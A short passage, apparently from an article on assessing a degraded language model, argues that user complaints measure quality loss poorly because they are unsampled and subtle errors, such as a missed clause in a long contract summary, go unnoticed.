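Complaints are also a poor way to measure a loss. They don't come from a random sample of requests, and users rarely have an undamaged model's answer to compare with. Some faults are obvious, such as a Thai greeting that the token corruption could put in the middle of an English reply. But a person who asks for a summary of a 200-page contract may never find out that the model missed a clause on page 12.
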